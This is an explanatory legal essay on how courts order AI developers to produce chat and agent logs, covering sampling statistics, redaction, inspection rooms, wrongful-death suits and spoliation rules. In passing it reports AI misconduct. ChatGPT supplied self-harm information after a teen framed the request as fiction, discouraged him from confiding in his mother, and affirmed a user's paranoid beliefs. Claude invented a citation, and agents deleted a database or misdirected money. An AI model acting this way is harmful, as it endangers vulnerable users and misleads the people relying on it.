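OpenAI argued that Rule 26 requires a judge to choose a less burdensome method when one is available. Stein found no authority for this. The clause OpenAI cited requires judges to limit discovery that a party can get more cheaply or easily from "some other source", but OpenAI was proposing a different way to use the same source.

The standard of review was so lenient that Stein might also have upheld an order to produce only the logs that matched search terms. A California magistrate judge took a more traditional approach in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another copyright case. *Judicial Limits, Search Terms, and eDiscovery* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that the judge refused for the third time to give the plaintiffs a say in OpenAI's search terms, because they had not shown that OpenAI's productions were deficient. A plaintiff who wants unfiltered logs should therefore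 be ready to explain what a search would miss.

### The sample in Concord v. Anthropic

The California case that Wang cited in November was *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics. In May 2025 the California judge settled on a sample of 5 million records, and in August ordered Anthropic to produce all of them. OpenAI had told Wang in May that *Concord* was the "most pertinent and relevant" case on sampling, which put OpenAI in an awkward position when the publishers suing it cited *Concord* to argue that a whole sample should be produced.

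Even so, OpenAI had a good reason to distinguish *Concord*. It said that Anthropic had offered the whole sample without filtering it for relevance, so the judge never had to decide whether to force a developer to do this. The August order, as Wang quotes it, does refer to "Anthropic's proposed compromise". *Concord* shows that a developer can hand over millions of unfiltered records, but it gives little support for compelling one to. The OpenAI sample is also more than four times as large, because *Concord* counted each prompt and its reply as one record, and a ChatGPT conversation can contain many such pairs.

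### The order for another 88 million logs

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), required the parties to agree on how to de-identify them. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as "recently discovered".

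The order was short, and Wang promised to explain it later. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. That is likely one reason for wanting them. The 20 million chats run to November 2024 and probably include many filtered replies, so they may understate what the model did without the filter.

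In a July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI had assembled the set of 78 million before the Times sued, and had used it internally to measure how far ChatGPT infringed other people's work. The motion also accuses OpenAI of concealing the set, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If OpenAI had already collected the set for its own use, it could hardly have called it burdensome to collect.

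### Microsoft's Copilot logs and search index

The publishers also wanted records from Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot uses OpenAI's models. In March 2025 News Plaintiffs (2025) asked Wang to order discovery into every version of Copilot. Belanger reported that by January 2026 Microsoft had agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs but would not say when, and that the publishers had asked for an order requiring Microsoft to produce them immediately.

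Microsoft has since used Copilot logs as evidence in its own favour. In September 2026 it asked Stein to rule for it without a trial in the book authors' cases (*Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment*, 2026). Its expert had searched 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 replies that matched passages from the authors' books, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. An opponent who had seen only those 24 replies could not check how rare matches were, because the rate also depends on the conversations without a match. This supports the courts' view that chats without copied text can be relevant.

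Large requests can also fail. The authors asked for Microsoft's Bing Index, the database behind its search engine. Wang (2025) refused the request in October in *Opinion & Order Re: Production of the Bing Index*, but "without prejudice", so the authors can ask again.

### Applying the test to unsafe behaviour

Suppose an AI agent sends a company's money to a fraudster, and the company sues the developer for negligence. The logs of that transfer are clearly relevant. If the developer argues that such errors are extremely rare, logs of other customers' agent runs also become relevant, including runs where nothing went wrong, for much the same reason that ordinary chats were relevant in the New York case. If the developer admits the error and disputes only the amount of the loss, the company may get little beyond its own logs.

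Other customers' agent runs would probably be harder to get than consumer chats. They can contain passwords, contracts and source code, which are sensitive even without a name attached. The order for 20 million chats did not cover business or API customers, and Wang preferred classifiers for API logs. A judge might well start with counts of flagged transfers, then order the full text of only some of them.

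Internal test runs should raise fewer privacy problems, because they usually involve no members of the public. They can also show what the developer knew before release, which matters in a negligence claim. The developer would more likely object that the tests reveal trade secrets or contain dangerous material, such as working cyberattacks. A protective order can address many of these concerns. The company should ask for the runs as well as any report on them, since a report can leave out failures. A report that the developer's lawyers commissioned because of the lawsuit may be protected from disclosure, but the underlying logs usually are not.

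The publishers' experience also suggests that the first request should state explicitly that it covers uneventful runs. They asked only for logs "related to" their content, and OpenAI cited that wording in arguing against them.

Cost is also a problem for small claimants. If lawyers' review of agent logs cost $12 per log, as it would have for the Times's logs, reviewing 10,000 would cost about $120,000, perhaps more than a small company's whole claim. A narrow request for one account, one model version and a few days would have a much better chance of being granted.

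### Narrower rules in England and continental Europe

English courts also make parties disclose documents that harm their own case, but usually within tighter limits. Under standard disclosure, a party makes a reasonable search for documents that it relies on, or that help or harm either side's case. In larger business disputes, the judge ties disclosure to a list of issues and decides how wide the search should be. An English judge could order a big sample of chats, but would probably have been more receptive to OpenAI's proposal to search first.

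Civil-law countries generally have no equivalent of US discovery. In Germany, a judge can order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but will not normally let a claimant search an opponent's files for the basis of a claim. This is a serious obstacle for a claimant who does not know which logs exist.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and lets a judge order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and only individuals can claim under it, so a company like PocketOS could not use it to get an agent's logs.

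## How logs are handed over: samples, redaction and supervised inspection

When a judge orders a developer to produce logs, what the other side can check depends on how the developer provides them. The developer can deliver a random sample, the results of a search, or a copy with identifying details removed. It may show the logs only to the opponent's lawyers, require those lawyers to inspect them on its own machines, or give them to a neutral expert. Courts often combine these methods. The publishers suing OpenAI got a de-identified sample of 20 million chats, which they could read only under a protective order and OpenAI's technical controls.

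### What a random sample can measure

In a random sample, every log has the same chance of selection, so the share of relevant logs in the sample estimates their share in the whole archive. The outsider sees only a tiny part of the archive but can read that part in full. When relevant logs are rare, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of them the sample contains:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(number of relevant logs in the sample)

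The margin is a fraction of the estimate. The multiplier 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning about 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way would land within the margin.

The music publishers suing Anthropic in *Concord* argued with the company about how large this margin should be. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), both sides assumed for the calculation that 0.006% of records were relevant. The publishers wanted a 5% margin and Anthropic wanted 25%. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose about 11.3% in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), after experts for both sides had accepted anything from 10% to 25%. At the same assumed rate, the samples compare as follows:

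| Sample | Size | Expected relevant records | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 60 | 25% |
| Van Keulen's order | 5 million | 300 | 11% |
| OpenAI's production in New York | 20 million | 1,200 | 6% |
| Music publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% |

The comparison is rough because *Concord* counted single exchanges rather than whole conversations. Anthropic was right that a sample doesn't need to be a large fraction of the archive, because a million records drawn from a billion are about as informative as a million drawn from ten billion.

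Even if OpenAI's sample holds only 200 chats with relevant output, the low end of the publishers' estimate, the margin is about 14%, which is good enough for an overall figure. The sample is much less useful for tracking changes over time. If 1,200 relevant chats were spread evenly over the sample's 24 months, each month would have 50 chats and a margin of 28%. With 200 relevant chats, each month would have about eight.

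A developer could truthfully say that nobody found a single case of a behaviour in a sample of 20 million logs even though thousands of users had encountered it. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20 million, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain no cases about 5% of the time. An archive of 40 billion logs could then contain about 6,000 cases, and the more than 60 billion records that OpenAI has described could contain 9,000.

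Random samples are also a poor way to find a particular event. A sample of 20 million logs from 60 billion has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including any given conversation. Someone like Jer Crane, whose database an agent deleted, should instead ask for the records of the account involved.

In March 2025, Van Keulen (2025) usefully ordered Anthropic to keep each output together with its prompt, and barred it from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months of data it came from. Without such a bar, a developer could supply a sample and then dispute whatever it showed. The sample in the May order had 2.5 million records from the 27 days before the lawsuit and 2.5 million from the 156 days after. This allows a comparison of the two periods, but anyone who wants a rate for the whole six months has to weight each half of the sample by the total number of records in its period.

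### Missing and substituted logs

The arithmetic above assumes that every selected log still exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer draws 20 million logs at random, finds that 5% have since been deleted, and fills the gap with surviving logs. Suppose also that 0.005% of the surviving logs are relevant but 0.05% of the deleted ones were. The true rate is then:

(0.95 × 0.005%) + (0.05 × 0.05%) = 0.00725%

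The original selection would have contained about 1,450 relevant logs. The sample in which surviving logs replaced the deleted ones has about 1,000, so it understates the rate by 31%. That is well outside its 6% margin of error, and a bigger sample of surviving logs would be just as biased. Replacing deleted logs avoids this bias only if they were similar to the surviving ones.

In August 2025 the publishers chose nearly 20 million chats from a list that OpenAI had given them months earlier. Letting the publishers choose stopped OpenAI from picking convenient chats, but the delay left time for some of the chats to disappear. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI then substituted more than a million chats, or 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The effect on the results is unknown.

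The publishers' totals do not fully agree. Elsewhere in their brief, they say that OpenAI substituted 10% of the sample, "over two million logs". But 731,402 is 3.7% of 20 million, and a further 5% would bring the total to about 1.7 million. The discrepancy is too small to change the main point, since even 5% can matter if the missing chats were unusual.

The publishers also say the deletions and substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. Those chats are especially important to a newspaper because they can show ChatGPT using an article soon after it appeared. According to the publishers, the additional sets of 78 million and 10 million logs do not make up the shortage because they contain no such chats.

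OpenAI disputes the publishers' account of its conduct. In August 2026 it accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its conduct as routine discovery practice.

The sample excludes temporary and deleted chats as well as business customers' chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. A rate calculated from it therefore applies only to ordinary consumer chats that users kept. When a selected log is missing, a developer should leave the gap visible and list the log's date and any other surviving details, so that the other side can at least see whether the losses cluster in a particular period.

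### Searches that the developer runs

In a search by terms, the outsider supplies words or passages and sees only the logs that match. The string matching that OpenAI proposed in October 2025 requires choosing how many consecutive words must match. Requiring five will flag many chats that share only a common phrase, while requiring fifty will miss an article that ChatGPT has lightly edited.

Lawyers often check a search by reading a random selection of the documents it did not flag, but this works badly when the target is rare. If someone reads 3,000 unflagged chats and finds no copied articles, up to 0.1% of the unflagged chats could still contain copying, by the same arithmetic as before. That is about 20,000 chats in a sample of 20 million, and the publishers' expert expected at most 1,200. Someone would have to read about 600,000 unflagged chats to be confident that the search had missed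 no more than 100. A small check is much more useful for classifiers that sort chats into common categories, such as requests for news.

According to OpenAI, the publishers also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking, which US law protects as "work product". OpenAI replied that the parties had already negotiated search terms for other material in the case. That seems a good answer for ordinary keywords, but a list of the passages that a plaintiff considers most incriminating reveals more of its lawyers' thinking.

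The same protection can hide part of a plaintiff's evidence, so the tests an outsider discloses can be as selective as a developer's search results. The music publishers gave Anthropic the records they had relied on from their own tests of Claude, about 4,659 prompts and replies. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that a successful attempt to extract lyrics means less if it took hundreds of failures. Van Keulen refused such a broad request but left Anthropic free to seek specific facts later.

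### What de-identification leaves in

De-identification software masks information such as names, contact details and account numbers, but the outsider can still read the rest of the text. The publishers called this "anonymization", but OpenAI (2025) told the court that the term was wrong because its process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy.

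Private details can also identify a person when combined. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI cited this episode against the Times.

AI has since made this kind of re-identification much easier. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), the computer scientist Tianshi Li studied interviews that Anthropic had conducted using an AI interviewer and published without the participants' names. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. Scientists describing their own research are unusually easy to trace, so the rate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations is probably much lower. Even at 1 in 1,000, someone could identify the users behind 20,000 of the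 20 million chats in OpenAI's sample.

This supports OpenAI's claim that de-identification cannot remove all of the privacy risk. It does not show that the publishers' lawyers would try to identify anyone, and the protective order gives them good reason not to. The risk would be far greater if the logs leaked.

### The 19 billion redactions

Stronger masking protects users better but can also remove evidence. In its letter of November 14, 2025, OpenAI warned that its original masking process was meant for a sample the parties had already narrowed to relevant chats. If it had to produce the whole sample, it would strengthen the masking, which it expected to take another two weeks.

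OpenAI delivered the chats on December 15. According to the publishers' brief, OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, which it described as "intentionally robust". At a hearing on January 15, 2026, Wang worked out that this came to over a thousand redactions per log and asked, "How does that work?" Wang said that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable".

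Some of the redaction evidently removed details central to the case. According to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, the publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted the web addresses of their sites and articles. A researcher looking for copied articles would search for those addresses, so redacting them could make a relevant chat look irrelevant.

OpenAI produced a less redacted version on January 22, a week before fact discovery ended. The publishers say many redactions remained, including of some of their names and domains, and still hampered their searches. OpenAI had warned that it would redact more if it had to produce every chat, but that doesn't explain why it needed to redact a public newspaper's domain.

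Redacting an AI agent's logs could hide the error under investigation. If an agent sent money to the wrong account, a tool that masks every account number would hide the mistake. The developer could instead replace each number with its own code, used wherever that number appears. An investigator could then see that the money went to account B when the user had named account A, without learning either number. The parties should test the masking on a few hundred logs before the developer applies it to millions.

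### Limits on who may look

A protective order limits who can read the logs but leaves the logs unchanged. Its strictest label is usually "attorneys' eyes only", which gives access to outside lawyers and approved experts but not to the people who are suing. The publishers' lawyers told Wang that either this label or the ordinary "confidential" one would limit the ChatGPT logs to a select group bound by strict rules. They also asked to work through a secure remote connection (News Plaintiffs, 2025). OpenAI added technical controls that it says are designed to prevent copying and printing of data that isn't directly relevant (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*).

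The strictest label can make the evidence harder to understand. An engineer at a small company who saw an agent fail may be the best person to interpret the log, but may not be allowed to read it. In *Concord*, Anthropic had put that label on all 9,418 records of prompts and replies it had produced by then. Van Keulen ruled that "confidential" was enough for those records, but agreed that training datasets and detailed query counts could stay restricted to lawyers.

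Neither label makes the logs available to the public. An independent safety researcher who doubts a party's account of the logs normally cannot inspect them. A log can become public if someone files it with the court, and Van Keulen warned that a confidentiality label would not be enough to keep it sealed. Anthropic would have to justify sealing each log or propose redactions.

### The inspection room

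A developer can also keep the data on its own machines and let outsiders inspect it there. OpenAI first used this method for its training data. In September 2024 it told Wang that it had no efficient tools for searching that data, and offered the publishers' lawyers and experts a room in San Francisco with laptops for running their own searches. Wang called the arrangement "a very, very tightly controlled environment".

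Inspection lets outsiders examine original data that they could never take away, but they depend on the developer for the software, computing power and machines. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they asked for and had shut down searches in progress.

On November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on OpenAI's hardware. MediaPost reported that the publishers told the court they had "no reason to believe" this was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the publishers said they had to redo weeks of work.

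OpenAI blames a settings change that the publishers had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the publishers were wrongly using to store results, and that they only needed to rerun their searches. The training data itself survived, so OpenAI can fairly say that no original evidence was lost. But without a file name, a match may not show which dataset the text came from. An inspection order should let outsiders regularly save their programs and results somewhere the developer cannot erase them.

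Outsiders also need to know what is on the machine. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million ChatGPT logs it had been ordered to produce in March had been available on the training-data machine since April 2025. The publishers answered that this "makes no sense", because OpenAI had spent months opposing their production. If OpenAI is right about the date, the publishers had access to the logs for over a year without knowing it, which a complete index of the machine would have prevented.

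Investigators need an index, but they also have to understand the fields in each log. OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. Without such documentation, an outsider might mistake the time OpenAI stored a reply for the time the user received it.

### Giving the logs to a neutral expert

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint an expert who works for the court. OpenAI would give this expert the full logs, and the publishers would supply their search terms in confidence so that OpenAI wouldn't learn their strategy. The expert could then report how often ChatGPT copied articles and pass on only the relevant chats, so the publishers wouldn't read millions of strangers' conversations.

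Courts more often rely on experts hired by the parties. In *Concord*, two such experts disagreed about the size of the sample, and Van Keulen had to decide between them. Anthropic's side had used Claude to format a citation in its expert's statement, and Claude invented a title and authors for a real article. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph containing the citation and found that the error damaged the statement's credibility. A neutral expert can make mistakes too, but has less reason to favour either side's preferred margin of error.

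The parties can question a court-appointed expert under oath, but they may be unable to repeat the expert's work if they never see the logs. They usually have to pay the expert, which makes the method expensive for a small claim. A neutral expert also depends on the developer for the data. If the developer has replaced a million deleted logs with others, the expert's estimate will be as biased as anyone else's unless the expert can compare the delivered logs with the original selection.

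## Disputes over one user's conversations

A person who says that a chatbot caused a particular injury needs the full record of one account, which a random sample of millions of chats would almost certainly miss. Families in the United States have been filing lawsuits making such claims since 2024, mostly over suicides and killings. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three more against OpenAI in October 2026. In some of these cases the family found the conversations on a phone or laptop, but in others only the developer has a complete copy.

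### What the Raine family found

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his devices, found months of conversations with ChatGPT, and sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC, quotes the chats at length, so the family had the most important prompts and replies before any discovery.

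The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the last photograph Adam sent scored 0%. The lawyers do not explain where they got these scores. They may have run the chats through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which produces such scores and is available to outside developers. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have known, but to prove what it did know, the family would need the scores OpenAI recorded at the time and any record of staff looking at them.

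The parents could not have found any chats that Adam had deleted. Under OpenAI's published 30-day rule, even a chat he deleted on the day he died would have been gone by about May 11, two days before Wang ordered the company to stop erasing deleted chats.

### Two readings of the same chats

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related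 litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting "selective portions" of the chats.

This accusation has some merit. The family's lawyers replace one of ChatGPT's replies with a note in brackets, "[Initially resists, providing crisis resources]", and then quote the next reply, in which it gave Adam the information after he claimed to be writing a character. The note is a fair summary, but readers can't tell from it how firmly ChatGPT resisted. In their introduction, the lawyers also end a quotation from one of ChatGPT's last replies with a full stop, leaving out a qualification that follows in their longer quotation later on.

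OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is selective because it leaves out what else ChatGPT wrote. Edelson PC alleges that two weeks before Adam died, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother. The family's counts have a similar weakness. The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But a reply that gives a suicide hotline's number also mentions suicide, so this total may include some of the replies that OpenAI counts as referrals.

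Both sides can use the same message. Shortly before his death, Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's argument about earlier causes. The family's lawyers quote the message because ChatGPT replied by offering to help him write a letter to his parents. They have dated this exchange once to five days before his death and once to the day before. The timestamps in OpenAI's log should show which date is right.

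A fairer summary would list every flagged message with its time and ChatGPT's complete reply. One person could do this by hand for all 377 messages in a few days. Outsiders could not do it at first because OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal, and *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* was written without access to them. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest.

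### When only the developer has the full record

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. In publicly available chats, ChatGPT affirmed his belief that Adams was spying on him, but Fortune (2025) reported that none of these chats specifically discussed killing her or himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December and alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide the full chat history. Dataconomy reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. The estate had to write its complaint without knowing whether the missing chats showed ChatGPT encouraging violence or urging Soelberg to see a doctor.

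Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that case in favour of the one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two estates probably need the same chats, but only Soelberg's represents the person who wrote them. The New York preservation order may help both, since OpenAI should have kept anything Soelberg deleted between mid-April and his death.

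Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and she sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, in Florida. In September 2025 she told a US Senate committee that the company had called her son's last messages confidential trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to read them. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the messages from her, because a boy's conversation with a chatbot reveals little about how the company built it, and a protective order could cover whatever it did reveal. A judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, but the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on whether the messages are trade secrets.

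### Ways to get a user's own record

A user or family has four main ways to obtain the record:

| Route | Who can use it | What it usually provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account export | Anyone with access to the account | Surviving prompts and replies, with dates | Deleted chats, safety scores and staff notes |
| Access request under privacy law | A living user in the EU, the UK, California and some other places | The personal data the company holds, normally within a month in the EU or 45 days in California | Trade secrets and other people's data |
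| Estate's request | The executor of a user who has died | A list of communications, and their contents if the user agreed or a court orders it | Internal records |
| Discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | Relevant chats and internal records | Nothing arrives until after the family has sued |

An export is the quickest way for a user to get their conversations. An injured user should make one before closing the account, since closing it normally leads to deletion. An access request can produce more, because personal data under the GDPR includes what a company has recorded about someone as well as what the person typed. A user could therefore reasonably ask for safety scores and any flag on the account. People have also used the right of access to challenge automated decisions. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, though EU countries can make their own rules for it.

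Most US states have adopted some version of a model law on dead people's digital accounts. A teenager is unlikely to have left instructions about chat logs, so under the law's default, the parents of a teenager who died would need a court order to get the contents. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held, in a case about a dead man's Yahoo email, that executors can consent to disclosure on the user's behalf. That consent permits a provider to hand over the messages but does not oblige it to.

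Of these routes, only discovery reliably gives access to staff messages, the exact model version and the instructions the model was running under. A family that already has the chats should still ask for OpenAI's copy, because it can show whether anything is missing from theirs.

### Asking for somebody else's account

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT logs. She alleges in Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that he used ChatGPT to write dozens of false psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. OpenAI had deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and upheld the decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day. Doe knew this only because he had blind-copied her on his emails to the company.

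Doe asked for the user's complete logs and account activity, along with OpenAI's internal messages about the flag and its handling of her abuse report. OpenAI suspended the account but did not agree to give her the logs. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to provide them to her lawyers within four days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The article mentions no order for the internal messages. The logs can help Doe judge what danger she is in, but her negligence claim depends heavily on why OpenAI let him back, which she cannot learn from his chats.

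Her lawyers also cited the titles of two of his chats, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh, who read the exhibits, guessed that the second concerned the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy. The full chat would probably show whether he is right. Volokh's main concern was that the court had cut off the man's access to ChatGPT without hearing from him. The same concern applies to the court's decision to give his private conversations to someone he is accused of stalking, even if the danger to her justified it.

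OpenAI has also tried to keep logs out of public view after they reached a court. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal all of Van Rootselaar's chats. Corley ordered their release on December 8 with narrow redactions, but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed sealing the chats.

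OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but Van Rootselaar opened another. A request for logs should therefore name the person and every account linked to them, because a request for only one account could miss the conversations closest to the event.

### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that bars companies from disclosing the contents of messages they carry or store for the public. The Act has exceptions for consent and for police with a warrant, but none for a subpoena in a civil case. Courts therefore usually refuse to make an email provider give a user's messages to someone suing that user, and tell the litigant to seek them from the user instead. Details such as login times have much weaker protection.

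Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The dispute was about sealing, so another judge could still decide differently when someone asks OpenAI to produce chats. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably bars civil subpoenas for the contents of chats. Stanford CIS (2026) contends that the Act covers both prompts and replies, and that police therefore need a warrant for them.

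The Act's wording suits email better than chatbots. It covers services that let people send messages to each other, but a ChatGPT user is arguably writing to OpenAI, and the recipient of a message can normally agree to disclose it. The Act also covers companies that store or process data for customers, which seems closer to what ChatGPT does, but only if the company may not use the contents for other purposes. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' chats unless they opt out. The argument for protection therefore looks weaker for consumer accounts than for business accounts, which OpenAI does not train on by default.

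The Act would not be a serious obstacle for the Raines, because a user's representatives can probably consent. It would be a much bigger obstacle for Doe or Adams's estate, who want the chats of someone who hasn't consented. A request can also fail because the records are protected as legal work product. A judge blocked a company's subpoena to OpenAI on that ground in June 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. The company had sought the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, a former president it was suing, because it wanted the prompts and replies behind his court filings.

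### Why one account cannot show how often something happens

A request for one account exposes one user and the people that user wrote about, so the developer doesn't need to mask millions of strangers' details the way OpenAI did in New York. The user is often the claimant or has died, and families can ask for the most painful passages to stay sealed.

But even a complete transcript of Adam Raine's chats cannot show how many other teenagers got similar replies from ChatGPT. Counting lawsuits doesn't help much, because people generally sue only when something has gone badly wrong. The frequency of such replies can affect the outcome of a case. As Seeborg pointed out in the Soelberg case, a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends partly on which risks it knew about. A common failure is harder to overlook than a rare one.

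The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, try to fill this gap with OpenAI's own test results. They note that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, passed 100% of tests on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with longer conversations. Testers choose difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the difference between the two scores is good evidence that the single-prompt tests missed a weakness.

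A family could also ask OpenAI for counts, such as how many long conversations its classifier flagged for self-harm and how often staff stepped in. The counts would not expose anyone else's chats. But if the classifier did score Adam's last photograph at 0%, they would leave out cases like his.

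## What happens when logs are deleted or concealed

When a developer deletes a log it should have kept, a judge has to decide what consequences the developer should face. Lawyers use the term "spoliation" for the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In US federal court, Rule 37(e) sets the penalties when the lost evidence is electronic. Other parts of Rule 37 deal with a developer that still has a log but conceals it. The publishers suing OpenAI accuse it of both deleting and concealing logs.

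### The steps of Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) amounts to six questions:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have a duty to preserve the log? | No penalty | Next question |
| Is the log lost? | No penalty under this rule, though the judge can order the developer to produce the log | Next question |
| Did the developer fail to take reasonable steps to keep it? | No penalty | Next question |
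| Is it impossible to restore or replace the log? | No penalty under this rule, and the claimant uses the substitute | Next question |
| Did the loss prejudice the other side, meaning harm its case? | No penalty unless the developer acted with intent | Measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
| Did the developer intend to deprive the other side of the log? | Nothing beyond those measures | The judge may presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or enter judgment against the developer |

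An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. A judge who finds intent can draw one without separately finding prejudice. To cure prejudice, a judge might take milder measures, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss or barring the developer from making an argument that the other side could have tested against the log.

Suppose again that an agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account on March 2. The customer's lawyer writes to the developer on March 23, but nobody turns off the automatic 30-day deletion, and the system deletes the log on April 1. The customer may have its own copy of the prompts, and the bank has a record of the transfer, but only the developer had the reasoning trace. If an engineer forgot to turn off the deletion, the judge could stop the developer from arguing that the customer's instructions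 had confused the agent. If a manager had read the trace and told the engineer to let the deletion run, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the trace was damaging to the developer.

### Why carelessness is not enough for an adverse inference

In 2002 the federal appeals court for New York held in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial* that negligence alone could justify an adverse inference. One side had failed to produce emails from its backup tapes in time for trial. The court reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence.

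The Rules Committee expressly rejected that standard for electronic information in 2015. Its note explains that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit probably expect it to hurt them, while people who lose evidence by accident may have lost something helpful. An inference against a careless party could therefore affect the trial more than the lost information would have. Fear of the old standard had also led companies to keep far too much data, which the committee wanted to stop.

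This reasoning fits automatic deletion of model logs, because a program that erases every log after 30 days erases helpful and damaging ones alike. But it doesn't fully answer the older argument about who should bear the risk. The developer sets the retention period and can suspend deletion, while its customers usually can't tell what it has already deleted.

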